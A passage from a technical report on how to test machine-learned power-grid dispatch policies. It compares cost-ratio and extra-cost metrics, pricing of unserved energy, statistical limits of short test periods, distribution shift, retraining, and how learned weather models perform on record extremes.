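The network may be part of the problem, since a hundred weights may be too few to represent a good rule even for winter. Li and colleagues did not test it on January and February days held back from training, which would have shown how large its worst ratio was without seasonal change. March and April are the closest substitute, but Li and colleagues give no figures for those months. They also do not report whether retraining the network from different random starting weights would have produced similar failures.

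None of the methods in the 2023 comparison used a forecast, except the offline optimum, which had perfect knowledge. This made the comparison between the network and the baselines fair, but an operator would normally know that a windy day was coming. Model predictive control with an ordinary weather forecast might have beaten all three, but Li and colleagues did not include it.

Adding the missing grid constraints could change the result in either direction. Limits on ramping and output would block some of the network's worst decisions, such as a sudden large move in the wrong direction. They would also make other mistakes harder to correct, because a plant producing 100 MW too little when the wind drops may need hours to make up the difference.

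## What does "worst case" measure, and how should it be tested?

The network's ratio above 50 doesn't tell an operator how much money it lost. Two invented days show why:

| Day | Optimal cost | Policy's cost | Cost ratio | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| B | 10,000 | 12,000 | 1.2 | 2,000 |

The policy has a far worse ratio on day A, but it loses about 40 times as much on day B.

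The largest cost ratio over these two days is 50, and it depends only on day A. The normalised average cost is 12,050 divided by 10,001, or 1.205, and nearly all of it comes from day B. It equals the average of the daily ratios weighted by each day's share of the total optimal cost. Day A's share is about one in 10,000, so a perfect dispatch on day A would lower the normalised average cost only to 1.200. The unweighted average of the two ratios is 25.6. A paper that reports an "average cost ratio" therefore needs to specify which average it uses.

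### Why a steady day can produce a huge ratio

Suppose a plant starts at 100 MW and net demand stays at 100 MW all day, except for one hour at 101 MW. With α = 0.2, the optimum is to hold the plant at 100 MW, for a total penalty of 0.2. A policy that raises output to 102 MW in the first hour and stays there incurs a penalty of 2 for ramping and 9.4 for mismatches. Its total of 11.4 is 57 times the optimum, but only 11.2 above it.

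On the day with the 500 MW evening rise, the tracking baseline costs 850 and the optimum costs 570. The baseline's ratio to the optimum is only 1.49, but it costs 280 more, which is 25 times the excess in the previous example.

A high ratio on a low-cost day is still worth investigating, because a policy that changes a plant's output for no reason has a fault that may cost more on another day.

The largest ratio in a test is also only a lower bound on the competitive ratio, which covers every possible input. Adding test days can raise the largest observed ratio but never lower it, so a policy will tend to look worse on this measure after a ten-year test than after a one-year test.

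### Which measure answers which question?

| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised average cost | How much more than the optimum does the policy cost over the whole test? | How the losses fall across days |
| Largest cost ratio | How far above the optimum can a day's cost be, in proportion? | The amount of money |
| Largest extra cost | How much did the most expensive failure cost? | How often failures happen |
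| High-percentile cost ratio | What ratio do only 1% of days exceed, say? | How bad those days are |
| Conditional value at risk | How bad are the worst few per cent of days on average? | The single worst day |
| Unserved energy at the value of lost load | What do shortages cost customers? | Which customers lose power, and for how long |
| Constraint violations | Could the grid carry out the schedule? | The cost of a feasible schedule |

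The extra cost is the policy's cost minus the optimal cost, rather than the ratio of the two. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) calls an upper bound on this difference the "competitive difference". The difference grows with the size of the grid and the length of the test case, so it suits comparisons on the same grid over the same period. An operator may also want to subtract the current dispatch rule's cost from the new policy's cost, since the choice is between those two.

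Some definitions of the competitive ratio combine the two approaches. Li and colleagues define a ratio λ such that, on every input, the policy's cost is at most λ times the benchmark's cost, plus a fixed allowance B. With B = 50, day A meets the requirement at λ = 1, but day B needs λ = 1.195 and becomes the worst case. Li and colleagues set B to zero in their experiment, so even tiny losses on days with very low costs counted in full.

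The choice of measure can also favour one type of algorithm. Researchers in online learning often report regret, the extra cost relative to the best constant decision. Andrew and colleagues prove that, even for one output and linear costs, no algorithm can have both regret that grows more slowly than the number of periods and a competitive ratio that stays below a fixed constant. A paper that reports only an algorithm's excellent guarantee on one of these measures therefore omits a poor guarantee on the other.

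### Percentiles and the average of the worst days

A percentile shows where the bad days begin but not how bad they get. Consider the extra costs of two policies over 100 days:

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost on 95 ordinary days | 10 each | 10 each |
| Extra cost on the other five days | 100 each | 100 on four, 5,000 on one |
| Average | 14.5 | 63.5 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 10 |
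| 99th percentile | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 100 | 1,080 |
| Maximum | 100 | 5,000 |

Both percentiles are the same for P and Q, although Q had one disastrous day. The average of the worst 5% differs. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and financial firms also use it. At level δ, CVaR is the mean of the worst 1 − δ share of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average when δ = 0 and approaches the worst outcome as δ approaches 1, so an operator can decide how much weight to give rare days by choosing δ.

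CVaR can average over different sources of randomness. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (Christianson, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies it to algorithms that make random choices, averaging over the worst of those choices on a fixed input. For a rule that makes no random choices, this measure equals the ordinary competitive ratio at every δ. Li and colleagues' trained network always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the useful CVaR for such a policy is one that averages over days.

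High-percentile ratios also don't fully solve the problem of cheap days. Li and colleagues' 2022 data-centre study proves a bound on the cost ratio of their corrected network that holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%. One term in the bound has the smallest optimal cost of any possible input in its denominator, so the bound is infinite if that cost can be zero, even though the 99th percentile in a test might look fine. Errors that are strongly related from hour to hour also loosen the bound.

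### Pricing a shortage

When the policy leaves demand unserved, its calculated cost depends on the price the researcher assigns to each missing megawatt-hour. US regulators and researchers use very different values. Brattle estimated $35,685 per MWh for Texas. Federal regulators allowed MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, to raise its value from $3,500 to $10,000 per MWh (Cook, 2025, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*).

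The loss per MWh also depends on the type of customer. Sergici notes in *Value of Lost Load (VOLL) Study for the ERCOT Region* that the Texas estimates for small businesses are at the high end of published figures. These businesses lose a moderate amount in each outage, but they use so little electricity that the loss per MWh is very high.

Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, show how much the price can affect a comparison. They studied 72-hour unit commitment cases on a simplified Irish test system with 51 thermal plants. One of their simple rules switches on plants from the cheapest upwards until total capacity exceeds net demand by a chosen margin. They priced unserved energy at $12,533 per MWh and surplus energy at $500. The extra costs below are relative to the optimum for the same problem.

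| Capacity margin | Extra fuel and start-up cost | Extra cost including penalties | Demand served | Cases with less than 1 MWh unserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 24.3% | 99.84% | 19% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 14.1% | 99.91% | 52% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 11.1% | 99.95% | 58% |
| 20% | 7.1% | 10.1% | 99.98% | 66% |

The rule with no margin has the lowest fuel and start-up costs of the four, but the order reverses completely when the cost includes shortages. That rule served 99.84% of demand but left a noticeable shortage in four out of five cases.

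The paper doesn't give the price at which the 0% and 20% margins cost the same, but the table allows a rough estimate. If nearly all of the penalty comes from unserved energy, that price is about $3,500 per MWh, which was MISO's official value until 2025. At that price, a margin of 5% or 10% would be cheaper than either, so researchers who use different official values could recommend different rules from the same results.

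A test should therefore report production cost and unserved energy separately before combining them. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) does this for a small unit-commitment problem. When the distribution of demand changed, a conventional learned policy almost never started a generator that the grid sometimes needed. Its total cost over 30 test runs was $11,023, including $4,850 in penalties for unserved demand. Because leaving the generator off saves fuel, this failure would have looked like an advantage if the test had measured only production cost.

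### Planners use several measures at once

Even the amount of unserved energy doesn't fully describe a shortage. In *Beyond 1-day-in-10-Years*, Stenclik compares California's rolling blackouts of August 2020 with the Texas outages of February 2021. The two events had a similar number of days with a shortfall, two in California and three in Texas. But California's shortfalls lasted 6 hours and left 2,700 MWh unserved, while those in Texas lasted 71 hours and left 990,000 MWh unserved.

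At Brattle's value, that energy would be worth about $96 million in California and $35 billion in Texas. The Texas figure is very rough because Brattle's survey asked about a one-hour outage. A megawatt-hour lost on the third freezing day may do much more harm than one lost in the first hour.

Some planners therefore set several limits. Belgium limits shortfalls to an average of 3 hours a year and to 20 hours in a year at the 95th percentile. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Council sets resource adequacy thresholds for Ninth Power Plan* (2025) describes four limits for the US Pacific Northwest. The power system may need emergency measures in no more than one year in five on average. In 39 years out of 40, the emergencies must also stay within eight hours, 1,200 MW and 9,600 MWh. None of these limits restricts how bad the fortieth year may be, a weakness shared by all percentile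 limits.

These standards are for deciding how many plants to build, but the same approach works for testing a dispatch policy. Two policies can leave the same amount of energy unserved but have very different effects if one causes many small shortages that reserve can cover and the other causes one large blackout.

Tests should count constraint violations separately from cost, because ignoring a constraint can barely change the average cost and still produce schedules that no operator could use. Pramita and O'Sullivan left out some shutdown limits that would affect 12 of their 51 plants. Including these limits would change the optimal cost by less than 0.3% on average, but some schedules would need adjusting.

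### What can one autumn show about rare days?

Suppose a policy runs for the 122 days from September to December without a serious failure. If each day independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^122. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/122, or 2.5%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about nine days a year.

Medical researchers use the same calculation when a drug trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper bound on the risk as 3/n when a trial has more than 30 participants, and warns against treating zero observed events as zero risk.

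Even the bound of nine days a year holds only if the rest of the year is like autumn. For the autumn months alone, the bound is three failures a year. A policy would need to run for about three years without a failure to bring the bound down to one day a year, and for about 30 years to bring it down to one day in ten years, the traditional standard for shortfalls in North American planning.

One observed failure is also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If all the extreme ratios in Li and colleagues' autumn test came from a single day, a 90% confidence interval for the frequency of such days would run from about one every six or seven years to 14 a year.

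Overlapping test windows make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If a researcher treated the roughly 2,900 windows in Li and colleagues' autumn test as independent and saw no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/2,900, or about 0.4 days a year. That is less than a twentieth of the correct bound for 122 independent days.

Even separate days are not fully independent, because a storm or a windless spell can last several days. If weather came in independent three-day spells, 122 days would contain only about 41 of them. The upper bound would still be about nine failures a year, but each failure would be a spell with up to three bad days.

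CVaR is also imprecise with so little data. The worst 5% of 122 days is about six days, and one storm could account for half of them.

One year may also be unusually easy or hard. *Robust Capacity Expansion Modelling for Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) designed the cheapest German energy system separately for each of 40 weather years. The annual cost ranged from 96.4 to 113.6 billion euros, or from 9% below to 7% above the result for the usual reference year. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) found that a site's energy cost calculated from a single weather year typically had a standard deviation of 11.5% around the site's long-run average, and that a few years were much more expensive than the rest.

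Both studies design new power systems, so these percentages don't apply to the losses of a dispatch policy. But they show that a difference of a few per cent between two policies could depend on which year the researchers used. Testing both policies on the same days removes some of this variation, but it can't show how either would perform in a kind of year missing from the data.

Simulation can extend the historical record by combining past conditions in new ways, which helps when the danger comes from two familiar problems at once. The Spokesman-Review reported that the consulting firm E3 simulated more than 2,500 years of demand and generation for the Northwest, based on past weather and hydropower data. The most likely cause of a shortfall was a winter cold snap in a year with little water for hydropower. However, 2,500 simulated years contain less information than 2,500 real ones, because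 they all draw on the same historical record.

### The scoring method can matter as much as the policy

Once a unit-commitment policy has chosen which plants to run, a separate program divides net demand among them. Pramita and O'Sullivan tried three such programs with the same 100 test cases and near-optimal choice of plants. The first spreads output across all running plants in proportion to their spare capacity, in steps of 5% of each plant's maximum. The second uses the cheapest available output each hour. The third does the same but plans four hours ahead, so it can start raising output before a steep rise in net demand.

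| Dispatch method | Cost relative to the benchmark | Unserved energy per case | Cases with less than 1 MWh unserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.130 | 459 MWh | 0% |
| Cheapest first, hour by hour | 1.090 | 5.8 MWh | 80% |
| Cheapest first, four hours ahead | 1.090 | Less than 0.01 MWh | 100% |

The same plants were switched on in all three rows, but the share of cases without a noticeable shortage ranged from 0% to 100%. Changing the dispatch method changed the cost score by up to 3.6%, which Pramita and O'Sullivan describe as comparable to the differences between the policies. It raised the scores of the simple rules by only 0.9–3.0%, so it also changed the gaps between policies.

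The choice of benchmark had an even larger effect. The competition's reference solution also used hydropower and storage, which the study excluded. As a result, even the best thermal schedule scored 1.090, and a reader who assumed 1.0 was achievable would wrongly blame the policy for the extra 9%. A fair comparison needs the optimum for the same problem the policy solves.

### A sounder test

A test should use data in the order an operator would receive it. Researchers train the policy on earlier years, choose its settings on a later block, and test it on a block after that. They leave at least several days between blocks so that the same storm doesn't appear in two of them. They can then move all the blocks forward by a season or a year and repeat the test.

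Random splits are less demanding. Pramita and O'Sullivan drew their 100 test cases at random from the competition data not used for training or validation. The competition has 2,621 three-day cases labelled 2021–2029, but those nine years contain only about 3,290 days. If the labels are real dates, many cases must cover the same days, and a policy may be tested on almost the same weather it was trained on. The study also gave every method perfect knowledge of future demand, wind and solar, so its results can't show how a policy performs when forecasts are wrong.

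The test should cover several years, and the researchers should report each season separately, with the number of independent days or weather spells. The policy should run continuously through each season, as in Li and colleagues' data-centre test. Policies that use forecasts should be tested with the forecasts available at the time, because giving them the actual weather instead would be an unfair advantage. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, similarly says in slides that long weather records used for planning should come with week-ahead, day-ahead and hour-ahead forecasts.

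Ordinary seasons may still contain no extreme events, so the researchers should add some deliberately. T&D World's *Planning for reliability needs to consider several criteria* reports advice from ESIG to include events more extreme than any in the historical record. The researchers should choose these events based on the weather or net demand, before they see how the policy performs. They should also keep results from these events out of the seasonal averages, because a hand-picked set does not show how often such events occur.

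More than one baseline is essential. In Li and colleagues' autumn test, for example, the myopic baseline beat the tracking baseline. For dispatch, a good set would include the operator's current rule, the best simple rule and model predictive control with an ordinary forecast. Every method should be tested under the same constraints and scored with the same program.

Pramita and O'Sullivan propose a seven-part reporting protocol that covers much of the rest. It asks researchers to give:

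1. the cost ratio and how it varies across test cases, with a second version that prices unserved and surplus energy
2. the share of demand served and the share of feasible cases, together with the dispatch method
3. the gap to an optimum for the same problem
4. the result of a simple rule with the same scoring
5. the average number of running plants, the unserved and surplus energy and, for policies that choose randomly, the amount of randomness
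6. the policy's score on its own training objective, compared with the simple rule's
7. all results for at least three training runs, and preferably five or more, from different random starting points.

The sixth item helps locate the cause of a failure. If the policy does worse than the simple rule even on the objective it was trained to optimise, training has probably failed. If it does well on that objective but badly on the real costs, the objective is a more likely cause. The seventh matters because chance can have a large effect on training. In one of the study's configurations, the extra cost including penalties averaged 112%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across three runs.

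The protocol doesn't require later test blocks, separate seasons or extreme events, but it needs them to test for distribution shift. Researchers should also publish the worst days in full, perhaps the ten with the largest extra cost and the ten with the largest ratio. For each day, readers need the date, the hourly net demand, any forecast, and the outputs and costs of the policy, the baselines and the optimum. They could then see whether a ratio of 50 came from a two-megawatt drift on a steady day or a plant that stayed off during a cold snap, and whether ten bad test cases came from the same storm.

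## What changes between training and use, and why does a learned policy suffer?

A policy can meet conditions unlike its training data because the weather is different, because the grid now reacts differently to the same weather, or because costs or equipment have changed. The cause matters because records from past winters help with the next winter but contain no data on batteries built since then.

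### The weather, the grid and the costs

The season changes how often each pattern of net demand occurs, even if the grid stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. In California, the most important hours change with the season. For 2027, CAISO wants many of the resources it counts on for steep rises in net demand to be available from 14:00 to 19:00 between October and February, but from 16:00 to 21:00 between May and August.

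The daily pattern of net demand changes too. For November 2027, CAISO expects the largest three-hour rise outside the day's main rise to be 17% as large as the month's largest three-hour rise. For September, it expects 52%. November days have one dominant climb, whereas in summer the second rise may just be another part of one long climb. A policy trained only on November data would have few examples of that longer climb, if any.

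The relation between weather and net demand can also change while the weather stays the same. Researchers often call this concept drift, though some use the term for any change in the data. Rooftop solar is the clearest case, since each new panel lowers net demand at sunny noons. Data from before rooftop solar became widespread can't include a day like the one Vorrath and Hannam (2026) reported in *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows*, when grid demand in one Australian state fell to 2 MW and rooftop solar provided 99.9% of supply.

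Large batteries tend to charge when solar output is high and discharge in the evening, which flattens the net demand left for other plants. A change in how their charging is recorded can also shift the data. Until 2025, CAISO used load data that included battery charging for its yearly assessment, and it has since used data that exclude it. Midday demand would therefore be lower in the newer data than in the data an older model was trained on, even though consumption had not changed.

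Data centres use a lot of power in any weather, so after a large one opens, a model that predicts demand from temperature and time of day will underestimate it around the clock.

Costs can change without any change in net demand. According to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), the price of natural gas at Henry Hub, the US reference point, was 59% higher in 2025 than in 2024, when western prices had been unusually low. If gas plants cover every mismatch in the simplified problem and the ramping cost stays the same, a 59% increase would raise α from 0.2 to about 0.32, and a move would pay for itself after just over three hours instead of five. A network trained at the old price, without price as an input, would keep setting the same outputs.

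*Stochastic Dynamic Power Dispatch with High Generalization and Few-Shot Adaption* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adds line faults and maintenance, which change the network. It also points out that two days with similar net demand can need different dispatches if the demand or the wind is in different places. An operator who monitors only total net demand could therefore miss the change. A plant closure is more drastic, because the policy may still assign output to the closed plant.

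### How fast is net demand changing?

CAISO's planning figures show how much a Californian policy trained on 2025 data would have to cope with two years later.

| | 2025, actual | 2027, forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest three-hour rise in March | 24,896 MW | 29,228 MW | 17% |
| Largest three-hour rise in December | 22,077 MW | 23,910 MW | 8% |
| Wind and solar capacity within CAISO | 25,992 MW | 32,214 MW | 24% |
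| Solar capacity on customers' premises | 18,682 MW | 21,185 MW | 13% |

As the whole pattern shifts, the gap between March and December nearly doubles, from about 2,800 MW to 5,300 MW. The 2025 rises would have been steeper if CAISO had not turned down some wind and solar plants at midday, especially from March to June.

The pace of change has been uneven. CAISO's planning categories imply that, from October to April, the largest secondary rise was about 40% of the main rise in the forecast for 2022 and 27% in the forecasts for 2024 and 2027. From May to September, the share was 50% for 2022, 37% for 2024 and 42% for 2027. By this measure, a policy trained on 2022 would have gone out of date within two years, while one trained on 2024 might have lasted much longer. The later figures are slightly less comparable because CAISO changed how it counts battery charging.

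Demand can also fall. California's load fell by 2% in 2025, with most of the decrease in the solar hours and the evening hours when net demand peaks, according to a CAISO market update (2026). A daily average would hide much of that pattern.

The longer-term projections are far outside any existing record. Slides from CAISO (2026) show net demand falling to about minus 54,000 MW on a spring day in 2040 and then rising by 68,000 MW in three hours, not counting any curtailment or battery charging. Operators would prevent this on the real grid, mainly with batteries and curtailment, but those controls will also change the data.

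### From an unfamiliar input to an expensive day

Training minimizes the total cost over all training days, so common days dominate. If a change in the weights saves 1 on each of 999 days and adds 500 to the cost of the remaining day, the total falls by 499 and the change counts as an improvement. The policy can therefore do badly on a rare day even if that day is in the training data.

The training objective does not limit a learned policy's output outside the training data. Li and colleagues (2022) used a network of rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network consists of straight-line segments, and far enough from the data it continues along the last one.

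Suppose the training data covers net demand only up to 150 MW, and two networks give identical outputs over that range. Above it, one network adds 0.9 MW of output per extra megawatt of net demand and the other adds 0.2 MW. If both output 150 MW at the limit of the data, then at a net demand of 300 MW the first outputs 285 MW and the second 180 MW. Both have the same cost on the training data, so training provides no basis for choosing the better one.

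An input can be unfamiliar without being extreme. The network receives the previous output and the current net demand together. The training data may include many hours with a previous output of 60 MW and many with a net demand of 140 MW, but no hour with both.

A wrong output then costs money, much of it for ramping. Li and colleagues prove that the network's worst cost ratio grows at least in proportion to the total squared distance between its outputs and the optimal ones, divided by the optimal cost. With their quadratic costs, an output that is 10 MW from the optimum for one hour in the middle of the day adds 1,050 to the total. On a steady day, 50 of that comes from mismatch and 1,000 from ramping away and back.

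The wrong output also becomes an input for the next hour. Suppose net demand is steady at 100 MW and a faulty reading leads the network to choose 110 MW in the first hour. The effect on later hours depends on how much of the error carries over each hour. The table again uses the linear costs with α = 0.2, under which the optimum for this day costs nothing.

| Share of the error carried into the next hour | Error in hour 12 | Mismatch cost over 24 hours | Ramping cost | Total |
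|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 MW | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 90% | 3.1 MW | 18.4 | 19.1 | 37.5 |
| 110% | 28.5 MW | 177.0 | 89.5 | 266.5 |

The tracking baseline always carries over 0% because it ignores its previous output. A network trained with expensive ramping will often carry over a large share, because staying close to the previous output saves money on familiar days. In an unfamiliar region, the share could be anything. If it were more than 100%, the plant would drift further from net demand every hour until it reached a physical limit.

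How the network learned also matters. If training runs the network on its own outputs, as in the 2023 experiment, the training days include some recoveries from its mistakes. Li and colleagues also describe training a network to copy another controller. If the examples contain only that controller's previous outputs, the network's first serious mistake puts it in a situation the examples don't cover.

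### What does the generalisation bound guarantee?

The 2022 study contains a theorem that relates average cost in use to the difference between training and use. It covers a network whose output passes through a fixed correction rule. In the simplest case, where training minimises only the cost after correction, the bound is

C(trained) ≤ C(best) + E + O(√(log(1/δ)/n) + D(P, P′))

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here P is the distribution of days in use and P′ is the distribution that supplied the training days. C(trained) is the trained system's average cost under P. C(best) is the lowest average cost that any choice of weights could achieve under P. E is the training error, meaning how far the trained weights are from the best possible fit to the training data. The number of training cases is n, and the O means that the last part holds up to a constant multiple, which the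 theorem doesn't specify.

The Wasserstein distance D(P, P′) is the smallest average distance we would have to move the training days to make them match the days on which the policy is used. More data from the same winter shrinks the term that depends on n but does not change D(P, P′).

The term with n is probably larger than it looks, because the study's 1,400 training sequences came from only 59 separate days. With n = 59, the square-root term is almost five times as large. The square-root rate is also optimistic for sequences of 24 hourly values, because the Wasserstein distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from can shrink much more slowly as the sample grows when each case has many dimensions.

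The bound limits an average, so it barely constrains how bad a single day can be. Suppose net demand is 100 MW all day on every training day. In one possible future, it is 102 MW every day. In another, it is 100 MW on 99% of days and 300 MW on the remaining 1%. If the distance between two days is their average hourly difference, D(P, P′) is 2 MW for both futures.

The network described earlier, whose output levels off at 150 MW, would lose 870 on each 300 MW day. One such day in 100 adds only 8.7 to the average daily loss.

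The average cost loosely limits how often large losses can occur. Since costs are never negative, at most 1% of days can cost 100 times the average or more. That still allows three or four such days a year, and the bound doesn't identify which days they will be.

The probability 1 − δ refers to the random sampling of the training data, so setting δ to 0.01 doesn't mean that 99% of days will have low costs. The study's separate bound on high-percentile cost ratios does concern individual cases, but it also contains D(P, P′), so it too becomes looser under distribution shift.

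The bound is an upper limit, so the cost may not rise even when D(P, P′) is large. The new days may be easier, as summer may have been in the 2023 experiment.

### What can retraining repair?

Retraining the policy on recent data as new data arrive brings P′ closer to P, but dropping old data makes n smaller. Using the last 100 days instead of the last 1,000 makes the square-root term in the bound about three times as large.

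Keeping old data helps more with ordinary seasonal change than retraining often does. A policy first trained in January and retrained every month still has no autumn data when its first autumn begins, while a policy trained on the past five years has data from five autumns.

The grid had less solar power in those older autumns, so their data need adjusting. CAISO does this in its forecast by multiplying 2025 wind and solar output by the expected growth in capacity. *SolarBoost* (2025) proves that such scaling leaves an error when capacity grows faster in some areas than in others.

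Suppose two suburbs each have 100 MW of rooftop solar, and the second then adds 100 MW. Scaling the old combined output by 1.5 treats each suburb as having 150 MW. On a day when panels produce 80% of their capacity in the first suburb and 20% in the cloudier second one, the scaled estimate is 150 MW but the actual output is 120 MW, so net demand is 30 MW higher than predicted.

A small correction can often adapt faster than a full model. In a forecasting and trading competition, solar capacity grew after the historical data ended, and forecasts trained on those data did poorly. *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025) kept the original model and added a polynomial correction with three coefficients, refitted every day. A few weeks of data can be enough to fit three coefficients but are too little to train a new network.

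Full retraining usually happens less often. In its longer tests, *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trained new models every month, using the latest month for validation and all earlier data for training. Even a new model's weights were therefore fitted to data at least a month old.

Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez (2026) provide the most direct measurement of what monthly retraining fails to correct. In *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift*, they used 2022 to 2025 data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to set the reserve held against errors in the day-ahead forecast of net demand. The size of these errors varied with the season, and their average and extremes changed from year to year.

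The researchers trained a model to give a range that should contain 90% of the errors, with 5% above it and 5% below. They refitted it every month on all the data available and tested it on 2024 and 2025. The range contained only 85.79% of the errors. Net demand was too low for the reserve in 4.95% of hours, close to the intended 5%, but it was too high in 9.27%, which can lead to shortages.

Some of this might have happened without any shift, because flexible models often fit their training data more closely than new data. But that would tend to make the range too narrow on both sides, so the lopsided result seems more likely to come from a change in the grid or its forecasts. Retraining on all past data is also slow to reflect such a change, since one new month made up only about 4% of the data in early 2024. The researchers didn't test a model trained only once, so the study can't show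 how much the monthly updates helped.

Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues then corrected the ranges using recent errors. A simple adjustment based on the latest 100 days brought total coverage to just over 90%, but still left more misses on the shortage side. A rule that adjusted each side separately brought the miss rates to 4.60% for surpluses and 4.85% for shortages. This second rule needed an average of 8,571 MW of reserve, counting both directions, about 14% more than the 7,535 MW for the uncorrected model. The researchers didn't estimate what the extra reserve would cost.

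### What retraining misses, and what it can break

None of these updates can prepare a policy for the first occurrence of something new. In the Texas study, the market deadline for the next day has passed by the time a day's results are available, so those results first affect the reserve two days later, after a one-day event has ended.

The correction is also gradual by design. After each day, the basic version of the rule changes its working miss rate by 0.005 times the difference between the target and that day's miss rate. If the reserve is too small in all 24 hours of a day, the working rate falls from 10% to 9.55%. That day's errors also make up 1% of the 100-day record.

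The rule's average miss rate provably approaches the target over time, even if the future doesn't resemble the past. This guarantee is stronger than the 2022 bound in one respect, since it doesn't depend on D(P, P′). But it covers only the average over time, and it applies to how often the reserve is too small rather than to the cost of a dispatch policy.

Another approach is to retrain only when the data change. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) describes a system, tested partly on electricity consumption data, that looks for changes in the statistics of the inputs and retrains for the affected periods. This avoids needless retraining, but the system needs some data from after a change to detect it.

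A detector that monitors only inputs would also miss a change in fuel prices if prices are not among them. The operator can catch some of these changes by calculating the offline optimum after each day and checking whether the policy's extra cost is rising. This should reveal a steady deterioration within weeks, but it won't reveal that a failure that used to happen once every three years now happens every year.

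Frequent retraining doesn't always help, even when nothing unusual happens. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) compared weekly and monthly retraining for models that forecast German reserve market prices. Retraining barely changed revenue, and some models did worse. The study attributes this to the small amount of new data, which could make up at most one-seventh of the dataset. Reserve prices behave differently from net demand, so the result is only a reason not to assume that a more recently trained model is better.

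Retraining can also make a policy worse. A policy retrained on 1 December using only the last 100 days of data has data back to 23 August, but none from the previous winter. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues avoid this by using the 100-day record only for the correction, while the underlying model keeps all the earlier years. Deng and colleagues warn of negative transfer, in which what a policy learned in one setting makes it perform worse in another.

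A policy's decisions can also affect the data used to retrain it. If the policy keeps too much gas power running at midday and then turns down solar farms to make room, metered solar output falls and recorded net demand rises. A policy retrained on those records would learn that midday net demand is high and might keep the gas plants running again. The operator can reduce this problem by recording how much solar power was available as well as how much the grid used.

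Each retrained version also has a shorter test record than the one it replaces. With monthly retraining, a version runs for about 30 days, and 30 days without a failure rule out only a failure rate above roughly one day in ten, by the same calculation as for a single autumn. Successive versions are usually similar, so some of the earlier evidence carries over, but a network can change most under conditions for which it has little data. Before using a new version, the operator can test it on a stored set of past bad days. This takes seconds for a small network, but the set can't include a kind of day that hasn't happened yet.

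## How well do learned forecasts hold up in extreme weather?

Dispatchers rely on forecasts of demand, wind output and solar output, all of which depend heavily on the weather. Machine learning can help predict the weather or convert a weather forecast into megawatts. In 2025, researchers found that learned weather models were more accurate than the leading physics-based model on average but less accurate on record heat, cold and wind. Since then, learned models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one have outperformed a physics-based system on record heat. The evidence is less encouraging for cold and wind, the main dangers in a winter storm.

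### From weather to megawatts

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves equations for how it will change. A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict those changes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that a learned model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Most learned models still take their starting conditions from a physics-based system.

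The grid operator then has to convert temperatures and wind speeds into megawatts. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states, explains how it does this for demand in its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). Three companies supply hourly weather forecasts for 28 weather stations. PJM averages them, giving more weight to the companies with the better record, and feeds the result into several models trained on three years of past data. It then takes a weighted average of the models' outputs. Finally, staff adjust the next day's forecast by hand, with extra attention to holidays.

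Converting a wind speed forecast into a power output forecast can magnify its error. Li and colleagues' formula cubes the wind speed, so a wind speed forecast that is 10% too low makes the output forecast 27% too low.

The output forecast can also be wrong even when the weather forecast is right. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, ice shut down about 13,500 MW of Texas wind capacity, according to ERCOT (2026). The loss of output was smaller because the wind had also weakened.

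### Average weather and record weather

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares three learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models are GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from Fudan University.

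The learned models were trained on weather from 1979 to 2017, and the main test covered land areas in 2020. A record was any temperature or wind speed beyond the 1979–2017 range for the same place and calendar month. The test year had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate weather events, since one heatwave can set records at thousands of neighbouring grid points.

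Across all weather, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind speed better at nearly all lead times. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times, which matter most for day-ahead decisions. The same pattern appeared in 2018, though Zhang and colleagues had no FuXi forecasts for that year.

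The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's temperature errors stayed roughly constant. The dispatch network in the earlier example, whose output levels off at 150 MW, has the same weakness as the learned models. These models also tended to fail on the same events, so averaging several of them would protect an operator less than the number of models suggests.

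### Misses and false alarms

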